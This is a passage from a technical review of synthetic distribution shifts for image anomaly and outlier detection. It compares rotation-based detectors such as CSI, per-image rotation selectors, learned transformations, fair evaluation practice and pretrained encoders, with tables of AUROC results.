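| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 62.7 | 61.1 | 61.7 | 63.4 |
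| CIFAR-100, MoCo v2 | 62.7 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SimCLR | 35.9 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MoCo v2 | 34.3 | 30.8 | 34.6 | 35.8 |

PNDA was best in every row, though it used rotation as a positive for only 12% of CIFAR-100 images and 31% of Tiny ImageNet images. When Miyai and colleagues varied this share by hand, the shares PNDA had found were close to the best. But they didn't test outlier detection or report what happens if training stops a few epochs too early or too late. The stopping point is probably harder to find for small datasets. The smallest MVTec AD category has 60 training images, which would leave only 12 for checking the rotation accuracy.

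### Selecting images that match the original data

Wang and colleagues, who labelled the rotation-agnostic images in CIFAR-10, developed a method that needs no early stopping. It first trains a network on the normal images with ordinary contrastive learning, leaving out rotation so that the network learns neither to ignore it nor to treat it as a sign of an outlier. The representations of the original images then serve as a reference set.

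The second stage trains a selector, a single linear layer that gives each image a score s based on its representation. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of 256 photographs and turn each to all four angles, which gives 1,024 candidates.
2. Divide the candidates into 256 pools of four, with one candidate at each angle.
3. Pick one candidate from each pool according to the scores. The method uses the Gumbel softmax, a form of random choice through which gradients can flow.
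4. Compare the 256 selected images with the reference set and adjust the layer to make the two more alike.

The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel measure like those in the tests of symmetry:

MMD² = E[K(a, a′)] + E[K(b, b′)] − 2E[K(a, b)],

where a and a′ are selected images, b and b′ are reference images, and K is their similarity. MMD is large if the selected images resemble each other more than they resemble the originals. An upside-down runway would raise it, because few original photographs look like that. A turned aeroplane in a clear sky would barely change it.

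If each pool held four versions of the same photograph, the selector could make the sets match trivially by always choosing the unrotated version, which would reproduce the original data. Wang and colleagues therefore shuffle the photographs within each angle, so that a pool might contain aeroplane B upright, A rotated by 90°, D by 180° and C by 270°. They also shuffle the order within each pool, so that the selector can't infer a candidate's angle from its position, and exclude the selected photographs from the reference images used in that step.

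Shuffling doesn't strictly rule out the trivial answer, because choosing the unrotated candidate from every pool would still match the original data well. But with the pool shuffled, the selector has to identify that candidate from its representation, and a single linear layer can't easily memorise thousands of photographs.

After training, the selector scores all four versions of an image, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. A rotated copy counts as normal if

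p(rotated copy) ≥ p(original).

Suppose the runway photograph scores 3 upright and 0, 1 and 0 at 90°, 180° and 270°. The probabilities are 81%, 4%, 11% and 4%, so all three rotated copies remain outliers. If the aeroplane in the sky scores 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, the probabilities are 24%, 29%, 21% and 26%, and the copies at 90° and 270° count as normal. Unlike PNDA, this rule can label some rotated copies of an image as normal and others as outliers.

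The example also shows that the rule is cautious, since a small difference in score is enough to keep the copy at 180° as an outlier. If all four versions are equally normal and only small errors separate their scores, each rotated copy will score better than the original about half the time, so about half of the wrong labels will remain.

### Accuracy of the selector

Wang and colleagues compared the selector's decisions with their hand labels for CIFAR-10. Recall is the share of rotation-agnostic images that the selector finds, and precision is the share of the images it picks that are rotation-agnostic. Averaged over the ten classes, recall was 88.9% and precision 84.7%. These two averages are swapped in the published table. Of the roughly 765 rotation-agnostic aeroplanes, the selector found about 697, and it wrongly added about 92 others. Recall was lowest for frogs, at 77.8%, and precision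 was lowest for dogs, at 71.4%.

PNDA did worse on the same labels, with a recall of 77.1% and a precision of 62.0%, so more than a third of the images it picked had a clear orientation. The fairest comparison is with a version of the selector that also used a network trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images. That version reached a recall of 93.6% and a precision of 90.3%. Using a network trained on the much larger ImageNet raised these to 95.5% and 93.5%.

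The selector also applies to shifts other than rotation. On house numbers, it classified nearly half of the 0s as vertically flipped, as expected, since a 0 looks the same either way up. It also found off-centre digits and some with the wrong class label.

### Effect on outlier detection

Wang and colleagues then used these decisions to train CSI. If a rotated copy counts as normal, the network no longer has to predict its angle, and training pulls the copy towards the original. All other rotated copies remain negatives, as in ordinary CSI. Wang and colleagues made a similar change to UniCon, a contrastive detector that groups the original images together and spreads out the rotated ones. The table shows the mean AUROC in per cent.

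| Dataset | CSI | CSI with selector | UniCon | UniCon with selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Cats vs. dogs | 88.8 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.3 |

The gains are small but consistent. On CIFAR-10, CSI's results in each class varied by at most 0.2 points across three runs, and no class got worse. Birds gained 1.3 points and cats 1.0, while cars, which have the fewest rotation-agnostic images, gained nothing. Across the ten classes, CSI's gain has a correlation of about 0.81 with the share of rotation-agnostic images. For UniCon the correlation is about 0.52, and dogs gained the most even though only 8.5% of them are rotation-agnostic, so correcting labels may not be the only reason for the improvement.

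The next table covers the six classes with a fairly high share of rotation-agnostic test images and separates those images from the rest. The AUROC figures are for CSI without and with the selector, and all figures are percentages.

| Class | Rotation-agnostic share | Rotation-agnostic, without | Rotation-agnostic, with | Other images, without | Other images, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 20.2 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
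| Bird | 18.6 | 90.2 | 93.1 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Cat | 24.4 | 79.4 | 85.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| Deer | 8.1 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Dog | 9.7 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| Frog | 12.9 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| Mean | – | 86.4 | 90.1 | 94.7 | 95.1 |

Most of the improvement is on rotation-agnostic images, as intended. However, the aeroplane figures for the two groups don't match the main results. If the outliers are the same, the AUROC for a class is the average of its two groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size. For aeroplanes, that average rises from 89.1% to 91.5%, but the main results show a rise from 89.9% to 90.6%. The two sets of results may come from different runs or use different outliers, so the 11-point gain on rotation-agnostic aeroplanes is less certain than the overall gain of 0.7 points.

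On MVTec AD, Wang and colleagues applied the selector to small patches and combined it with a more elaborate version of UniCon. AUROC rose from 89.8% to 90.6% for whole images and from 94.3% to 95.2% for locating defective pixels. CutPaste scored higher on both, at 95.2% and 96.0%.

### When a per-image decision is worth the extra stage

The method's first stage is a contrastive model trained without rotation. OOD-ness requires the same kind of model, so an engineer who has already trained one can reuse it. The selector then needs only 50 epochs of training for one linear layer. Without an existing contrastive model, the method adds roughly one full contrastive training run before the detector's own training.

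For horses and ships, where 2.5% of the images are rotation-agnostic, deciding per image improved CSI by 0.2 points, which hardly justifies another training run. If nearly all the images are rotation-agnostic, as with textures, it's simpler to drop rotation. A per-image decision makes most sense between these extremes, particularly if errors on the rotation-agnostic images are serious. For example, a camera pointed up at aircraft would mostly capture the kind of aeroplane image on which ordinary CSI does worst.

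One decision per category is enough if the category determines whether rotation changes the content. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) allowed rotation for only two of the 15 categories in MVTec AD, hazelnuts and screws, because these are the only ones whose normal images show objects at any angle. Their detector uses the rotated copies as positives, meaning additional normal examples.

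*DuoAD* (Tang, Huang et al., 2026) automated the same choice. It uses a pretrained network to measure the average similarity S between different unlabelled images of a category. It accepts a transformation if the similarity among the transformed images is at least S/(1 + τ), where τ is a tolerance. With S = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, the transformed images need an average similarity of at least 0.857.

With one normal reference image per category, this changed the AUROC from 97.5% to 97.7% on MVTec AD and from 93.3% to 93.2% on VisA, another inspection dataset. Both changes are smaller than the variation between runs. The method's main benefit is that nobody has to inspect each category by hand.

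Wrongly treating rotated copies as normal can do much more damage. In *SubspaceAD*'s transistor test, adding rotated copies to the normal images lowered the AUROC with one reference image from 96.6% to 89.1%. An engineer who is unsure whether rotated copies are normal should therefore leave them out.

### Other ways to judge a single image

If class labels are available, an ordinary classifier can judge the rotated copies. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) used one to build a dataset of handwritten digits, keeping a rotated digit only if the classifier assigned it to any digit class with at least 99.99% confidence. This added 22,483 rotated copies to the 60,000 originals. The rule suits that purpose, but in a detector trained on 6s it would wrongly count upside-down 6s, which look like 9s, as normal.

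Objects may also be free to turn only within a certain range. Urbano and Romero (2023), in *Self-Supervised Detection of Perfect and Partial Input-Dependent Symmetries*, estimate this range for each image without labels. A network first separates what an image shows from the angle at which it appears. The method then finds images with similar content and measures how far they are turned. If their angles are spread evenly between −θ and θ, their average size is θ/2, so an average of 30° implies a range of ±60°. A second network learns to predict the range directly from the image.

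A detector could treat rotations within this range as normal and use larger ones as surrogate outliers. Urbano and Romero tested their method on synthetic data, such as digits rotated by up to 60° or 90° depending on the class. They assume that similar images have the same range, which may not hold for an aeroplane in the sky and one on the ground.

### Learning the transformation itself

All these methods require someone to choose a transformation, which is difficult for data such as sensor readings, where there is no obvious equivalent of turning a picture upside down. NeuTraL AD, introduced in *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2021), learns its transformations together with the detector. Each transformation is a small network. In one version, it multiplies the input by a mask that depends on that input, so different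 recordings can lose different frequencies.

Let x be the original, x₁ to x_K its K transformed versions, and h(a, b) the exponential of the similarity between two representations divided by a temperature. The loss is

L(x) = −Σₖ log [ h(xₖ, x) / (h(xₖ, x) + Σ_{l≠k} h(xₖ, x_l)) ].

Each transformed version should resemble the original but differ from the other versions. If all the transformations left the input unchanged, every similarity would be the same and each term of the loss would equal log K, or about 2.5 for 12 transformations. Training can lower the loss by making the versions differ. Transformations that return the same output for every input don't minimise the loss either, because their output no longer resembles the original. The loss also serves as the anomaly score, since the learned transformations should work less well on unfamiliar inputs.

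Qiu and colleagues compared NeuTraL AD with a detector that predicts hand-designed transformations. The table gives the AUROC in per cent on five time-series datasets, with one class treated as normal.

| Data | Hand-designed | NeuTraL AD |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken Arabic digits | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| Signals for directing aircraft | 78.4 | 94.5 |
| Pen movements | 97.9 | 99.3 |
| Everyday movements and imitated seizures | 80.4 | 92.6 |
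| Racket sports | 87.7 | 86.5 |

The learned transformations performed best on four of the five datasets, but Qiu and colleagues used a tenth of the test data to choose their form, so the choice could draw on some knowledge of the outliers. They also wrote that they expected no benefit on images, where hand-designed transformations already work well.

PLUME, from Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation*, does learn changes for images, but it applies them to the representation x from a pretrained network. For each image, another network outputs two vectors, α and β, and the surrogate outlier is

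x̃ = (I + αβᵀ)x = x + α(βᵀx),

where I is the identity matrix. A penalty keeps β close to zero, so that the surrogate outlier stays near the original.

PLUME reached 84.5% on one-class CIFAR-10, almost ten points below CSI, even though its network was pretrained on labelled photographs. On SPARK, a set of synthetic images in which satellites are normal and space debris is abnormal, it reached 77%, compared with 69% for a method that adds learned noise to the pixels. Satellites have no fixed orientation, so one would want to avoid rotation with this kind of data. But Hermary and colleagues didn't run any rotation-based detector on SPARK. Their figures are also for the best training epoch, which a user couldn't identify without labelled outliers.

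Adapting the change to each image wasn't enough by itself. On CIFAR-10, PLUME's learned perturbations scored 76.8% without its contrastive loss, slightly less than random Gaussian noise at 77.5%. Adding the contrastive loss raised the score for learned perturbations to 83.4% and lowered the score for random noise to 73.7%.

Another approach transforms real outside images instead of the normal ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) do this by changing the detector's weights. If a layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W, then

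W(I + αA)z = W(z + αAz),

where A is another matrix and α sets the strength of the change. Changing the weights thus has the same effect as changing the input. Their method, DOE, looks for the change that most exposes the detector's weaknesses on the outside images, then trains the detector to cope with it.

With labelled CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, DOE reached an AUROC of 94.0%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary outlier exposure. Random changes to the weights gave 91.3% to 91.6%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on the search. DOE doesn't have to decide whether a rotated aeroplane is still normal, because it never uses altered aeroplanes as outliers. But it needs a collection of outside images, and it applies one change to a whole batch rather than a separate change to each image.

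## Validating the choice and deciding whether to use a synthetic shift at all

The only direct evidence that a synthetic shift helps is a comparison with the same detector trained without it, whether an engineer chooses the shift for the whole dataset or for each image. That comparison can go wrong in several ways, and on some data a detector with no synthetic shift does just as well.

### Testing a shift fairly

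A fair test has five steps:

1. Fix the shift, its strength, the length of training and the score before looking at any test outliers.
2. Train the same network on the same images without the shift, and keep everything else unchanged.
3. Repeat both with several random seeds.
4. Test both on several kinds of outlier, and on normal images taken under changed conditions.
5. Report the worst result as well as the mean.

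If tuning requires real outliers, they should come from different classes than the test outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) follow this rule in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of 40 methods. For CIFAR-10, they tune on 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet and exclude them from the test. For every dataset except the largest, they also train each network three times.

Figures from Hermary and colleagues suggest how much selection matters. For their detector, PLUME, choosing the best of three settings for each class raised the mean on one-class CIFAR-10 from 83.4% to 84.5%. Counting only the best run in each class raised it to 88.1%, almost five points above the original mean.

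Training length can also distort the comparison, because a baseline trained for too long would make almost any shift look useful. Yousef and colleagues trained SimCLR on single CIFAR-10 classes for thousands of epochs. Outlier detection performance peaked within a few hundred epochs and then fell considerably, although the features remained about as good for ordinary classification.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary. If five runs of each detector have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.3, and a gain of one point is fairly convincing. But when Hermary and colleagues replaced PLUME's learned changes with random Gaussian noise, the standard deviation on cars was 10 points. If both detectors varied that much, the standard error would be about 6.3, and even a ten-point gain could be due to chance.

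A mean can also hide a complete failure. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on five kinds of unusual input, with ImageNet photographs as the in-distribution data. The table gives AUROC in per cent for one network. Adversarial images contain small changes designed to fool a classifier, and ambiguous images show two known classes at once. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the training data, allowing for how much the data vary in each direction.

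| Score | New classes | Adversarial | AI-generated | Corrupted | Ambiguous | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 | 73.8 |
| Combination of several scores | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

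The first and third scores have almost the same mean, but the third rates most ambiguous images as more normal than ordinary ones. None of these detectors was trained with a synthetic shift. Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect that CSI has a similar weakness, because it multiplies its score by the length of the representation. Images from new classes tend to have short representations, but adversarial images may have unusually long ones.

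### Signs of failure

Most failures leave a recognisable sign, though some signs have more than one possible cause.

| Observation | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The detector does worse than the same model without the shift | Many shifted images are still normal, or the shift favours the wrong features | Repeat the invariance check and compare results for each kind of outlier |
| A four-way rotation classifier stays near 25% accuracy and a loss of 1.39 | The data look alike at all four angles, or training isn't working | Train the same classifier on upright photographs |
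| The transformation classifier does well on training images but is near chance on new ones | The network has memorised the training images | Test for invariance on more held-out images |
| The classifier is almost perfect from the start, but detection doesn't improve | The network recognises noise, seams or compression traces | Blur both groups slightly and test again |
| AUROC is high on surrogate outliers and low on real ones | Outlier alignment is poor | Add a few real outliers to training and see how much the result improves |

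Poor alignment is the easiest of these to miss, because an engineer without real outliers can measure performance only on surrogates. A benchmark may not reveal it either. Wahyudi and colleagues trained a classifier on synthetic defects, and on MVTec AD textures it did as well as one trained on a tenth of the real defects. On their carrier data, however, adding 5% of the real defects to the synthetic ones raised the AUROC from 70% to 81%, and adding 10% raised it to 88%.

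Making the surrogates look more plausible didn't solve the problem. Wahyudi and colleagues placed their artificial defects mainly on the carrier and matched their size to real defects, at 1–3% of the image. One specialised detector fell to 42% with these defects, which the researchers attribute to the altered areas being too small for it. Two others did no better with these defects than with their standard noise patterns.

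A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. *FLASH* (2026) examines whether synthetic defects can help set one, using a threshold fitted to real defects as the reference. An engineer with a handful of real defects can make the same comparison. If the two thresholds reject very different shares of normal images, the synthetic defects are a poor basis for setting the threshold, even if they were useful in training.

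### Wrongly resized test images

Sometimes the fault lies in the test set, as with the LSUN and ImageNet images in which faulty resizing had left visible noise. To show how easy these were to detect, Tack and colleagues devised a score that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

and measures how far this total is from the average for the training images. Three neighbouring pixels with values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 contribute 0.01 to the total, while a noisy 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 contribute 0.08.

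The next table compares this smoothness score with CSI, both using unlabelled CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Outliers | Smoothness score | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original | 95.7 | 97.5 |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet, original | 90.5 | 97.6 |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8 | 93.3 |
| House numbers | 85.9 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 89.2 |

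On the original LSUN images, CSI was less than two points better than a smoothness score that uses no information about image content. On the corrected images, the smoothness score failed, while CSI still reached 90.3%. Tack and colleagues sampled new images for the corrected sets, so the resizing may not account for the whole drop.

The artefacts also exaggerated the benefit of rotation. With labelled CIFAR-10, adding rotation to supervised contrastive learning raised the AUROC on the original LSUN images from 92.8% to 96.3%. On the corrected images, the AUROC rose only from 91.6% to 92.1%, a small gain compared with the variation between runs. For ImageNet, the gain shrank from 4.8 points to 1.9.

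Zhang and colleagues leave the faulty sets out of their benchmark, but other test sets can have similar problems. The house-number images have no known resizing fault, yet the smoothness score detects them well. Running such a score on each test set takes little time and shows whether a high AUROC is evidence that a detector responds to content.

### Conflict with robustness

Training with a synthetic shift teaches a detector to treat a change in appearance as a sign of an outlier, but normal images may change in the same way after deployment. A texture detector trained against noisy copies might reject good fabric photographed in dim light, where cameras produce more noise. One trained against 90-degree rotations might reject every image from a camera mounted sideways. The effect of tilting the camera a few degrees is harder to predict because training includes no small angles.

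Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag covariate-shifted images. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), an early study counted all such images as outliers, whereas later benchmarks count them as in-distribution. Guille-Escuret and colleagues count heavily corrupted images as inputs to detect. A detector that flags every blurred dog would therefore score well on their benchmark but badly on one that counts blurred dogs as in-distribution.

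Zhang and colleagues take the second view in their full-spectrum test. They add three groups of pictures to the normal test images: ImageNet pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions; pictures in other styles, such as drawings; and newly collected photographs of the same classes. Most detectors lost more than 10 points on outliers that resemble the normal classes. The simplest detector, which uses the highest class probability, fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. *ImageNet-OOD* similarly found that detectors tend to rate corrupted or restyled pictures of known classes as more abnormal than pictures of new classes.

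Altered images can help if training treats them as normal. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each training image and keeps the original label, raised the result from 60.8% to 63.1%. With a different score, it raised the result from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best in the full-spectrum test on outliers of this kind. It also slightly improved the result on the ordinary test without altered images, from 76.0% to 77.5% with the simplest score. In contrastive learning terms, these alterations serve as positives rather than shifts.

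In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) measured how lighting and camera distance affect industrial anomaly detectors. The anomalies were missing, extra or wrongly combined parts, such as two pushpins in a compartment that should hold one. They left each test image unchanged, darkened it by up to 60% or shrank it by up to 15% within its frame. Neither change affects whether a product is correct.

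Their own detector is a classifier trained on normal images and synthetic anomalies. A language model proposed ways each product could be wrong, an image editor applied them to normal photographs, and people checked the results. The table gives AUROC in per cent. CSAD and SALAD also train on synthetic anomalies, but they score images partly by comparing them with normal ones. PatchCore scores images only by comparing small patches of them with patches of normal images.

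| Detector | Unaltered images | Each altered condition separately | All conditions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 85.6 | 62.3 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| Classifier, brightness and size varied in training | 94.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Classifier, neither varied | 93.2 | 92.8 | 92.5 |

The middle column shows how well a detector separates good from bad products when all the images are equally dark or equally shrunk. SALAD does fairly well on this measure, but its scores shift so much between conditions that no single threshold works. Setting a separate threshold for each condition could recover that part of the loss. This would help CSAD much less, because it separates good from bad products poorly even within one condition.

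The classifier lost only 0.7 points in the last row, which is its fairest test because its training included neither of the test changes. Synthetic anomalies can't fully explain this small loss, because CSAD and SALAD use them too. Efe and Temizel suggest that their classifier learns to contrast good and bad products photographed under the same conditions, so a change in lighting affects the evidence for both. They did not isolate this cause, and they simulated the changes instead of moving a real lamp or camera.

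If this explanation is right, an engineer can reduce the conflict for rotation by applying mild noise, small tilts and brightness changes to both the original and the rotated images, so that none of these distinguishes the two groups. Reducing the conflict is harder when noise itself is the shift, because the surrogate noise would have to be clearly stronger than any noise expected from the camera, and the normal images would have to include the camera's own noise.

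The engineer should then measure false alarms. If a threshold accepts 95% of ordinary normal images but only 70% of slightly noisy ones, the false-alarm rate has risen from 5% to 30%. Repeating the measurement on a model trained without the shift shows how much of the rise the shift caused. No one seems to have published such a comparison for texture detectors trained with noise.

### Training without shifts

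Contrastive learning pushes the representations of all normal images apart, and with long training they spread over every possible direction. An outlier is then likely to land near some normal image. Synthetic shifts counteract this by adding shifted images for the network to push away from the normal ones. Yousef and colleagues instead change the network so that normal images stay closer together.

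Their main change is to rescale the network's output to length one before the final layers used in training. The network can then no longer reduce its loss by changing the length of a representation and has to adjust its direction, which kept the normal images more concentrated in their experiments. They apply this to SimCLR and to SimSiam, which pulls two copies of an image together and uses no negatives.

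The next table gives AUROC in per cent for one-class detection. In the "contaminated" columns, a tenth of the training images were really outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, contaminated | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 86.3 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| SimCLR, rescaled | 88.9 | 79.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| SimCLR, rescaled, with shifts | 92.9 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 82.8 |
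| SimSiam, rescaled | 91.7 | 86.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Rescaling helped SimCLR everywhere, especially with contaminated data. Shifts still added three to four points to rescaled SimCLR, so they weren't redundant on these photographs. SimSiam without shifts came within 1.2 points of the best result on clean CIFAR-10 and was ahead on the contaminated version.

Yousef and colleagues also combined scores from several layers of the network, which raised rescaled SimSiam to 92.5% on clean CIFAR-10. CSI reached 94.3%, so rotation is still slightly more accurate for clean photographs of upright objects. With contamination, SimSiam reached 88.5% and CSI 84.5%. SimSiam also needs one pass through the network per test image, whereas CSI needs 160. Yousef and colleagues didn't test textures, where avoiding an unsuitable shift should matter most.

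### Outside photographs and generated outliers

Outlier exposure, which trains on real photographs from other sources, requires no assumption about orientation. Zhang and colleagues compared it, using networks trained on labelled images, with rotation prediction and with VOS and NPOS, two methods that generate artificial outliers in the network's representation space rather than as images. "Near" outliers resemble the normal classes, and "far" ones don't. The figures are AUROC percentages.

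| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 88.0 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Rotation prediction | 92.7 | 76.4 | 81.6 | 92.6 |
| VOS | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| NPOS | 89.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 94.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 88.3 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

Outlier exposure performed best on all three sets of near outliers but did worse than an ordinary classifier on the far ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that it helps mainly when the training outliers resemble the test outliers. For CIFAR-100, the training and test outliers both came partly from ImageNet, although from different classes. Rotation prediction helped on CIFAR-10 but made near outliers harder to detect on the other two datasets.

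CSI reached 89.5% on the near outliers of CIFAR-10, only slightly better than an ordinary classifier, and it was less accurate on the known classes (91.2% against 95.1%). On CIFAR-100, the gap in accuracy on the known classes was larger (61.6% against 77.3%). Tack and colleagues found that rotation slightly improved accuracy on labelled CIFAR-10, so the loss of accuracy may depend on how the network is trained. An engineer who needs the classifier as well as the detector should measure the performance of both.

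Liznerski (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found that relatively few random outside images were enough to beat earlier methods on an ImageNet benchmark. A single well-chosen outlier gave 79.3%, but finding such an image could be difficult without labelled outliers. Ordinary photographs may also be as poor a match for specialised data such as leather as they were for greyscale clothing in the FIRM experiments.

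Generative models can produce outliers closer to the data. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports strong results with this approach, even when corrupted and restyled images count as normal in the test. For industrial images, *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images* (2025) argues that defects made with simple rules often look unrealistic and may prevent a detector from learning what real defects look like.

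*Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) proposes judging synthetic defects by whether the boundary learned from them also works for real ones. This is a better criterion than realism, which doesn't justify the extra work on its own. Efe and Temizel didn't compare their edited images with simpler cut-and-paste anomalies, so their strong results don't show whether the image editor was necessary.

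### Large pretrained encoders

The strongest alternative to synthetic shifts is a network that has already learned general visual features from a very large image collection. The engineer runs a few normal images through it, stores their features, and scores a new image by how far its features are from the stored ones. The simplest version isn't trained on the engineer's data, so it needs no surrogate outliers.

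With a pretrained encoder, a synthetic shift can improve almost nothing on the textures in MVTec AD. Tang and colleagues used DINOv3, an encoder trained without labels, with one normal reference image per category. Without transformed copies, they achieved an AUROC of 100% on carpet and leather, 99.9% on grid and tile, and 99.2% on wood. In the CutPaste study, detectors trained from scratch with rotation averaged 62.3% on the same five textures.

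Transformations can still help such an encoder if they are used as additional normal examples. When Tang and colleagues added rotated and flipped copies of the reference image, the result rose from 56.8% to 90.0% on screws, which lie at any angle, but fell from 92.8% to 91.9% on capsules, which have a fixed orientation.

Evidence on training with synthetic anomalies is mixed. *ADPretrain* (2025) compares several detectors using features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. GLASS trains on synthetic anomalies, while the other three model only normal features. The table gives AUROC in per cent on three inspection datasets.

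| Detector | Synthetic anomalies | MVTec AD | VisA | BTAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | No | 95.6 | 91.7 | 96.6 |
| PatchCore | No | 95.5 | 82.8 | 90.2 |
| CFLOW | No | 97.7 | 94.3 | 93.2 |
| GLASS | Yes | 98.3 | 93.3 | 92.3 |

GLASS leads by 0.6 points on MVTec AD but trails the best alternative by 1.0 on VisA and 4.3 on BTAD. After *ADPretrain* adapted the features to anomaly detection, PatchCore matched GLASS on MVTec AD, at 99.0%. The detectors also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using synthetic anomalies.

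Synthetic anomalies look more useful when the fault is a wrong combination of normal parts. For example, a bottle of cherry juice with a banana label contains nothing unusual in any small area, so comparing patches is a poor way to detect it. In Efe and Temizel's tests on unaltered images, the three detectors trained with synthetic anomalies reached 93% to 98%. LogSAD, which needs no training and compares images with stored normal features and written rules, reached 89.2%, and PatchCore reached 75.4%.

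Pretrained encoders can also fail on data unlike the images they learned from. Yousef and colleagues tested several on house numbers, with one digit as the normal class. The encoders scored between 61% and 70%, including one trained on a billion images, while the team's own method, trained from scratch without shifts, reached 94.9%. Those encoders predate DINOv2 and DINOv3. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier on DINOv2 features detected outliers better than a conventional network in every ImageNet test, but this doesn't show how it would perform on digits or unusual materials.

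The most informative experiment would be to train a detector on the same recent encoder with and without a shift, on data where the encoder is not already close to perfect. *ASBench* (2025) notes that most studies treat synthetic anomalies as one component of a larger method and don't evaluate them systematically. For textures, the 9.8-point gain from Gaussian noise on DTD came from a network trained from scratch in 2020, and no one seems to have published the same comparison with DINOv2 or DINOv3. So it is unknown whether noise would still help with these encoders, or whether they already capture the differences in grain that noise training was meant to teach.
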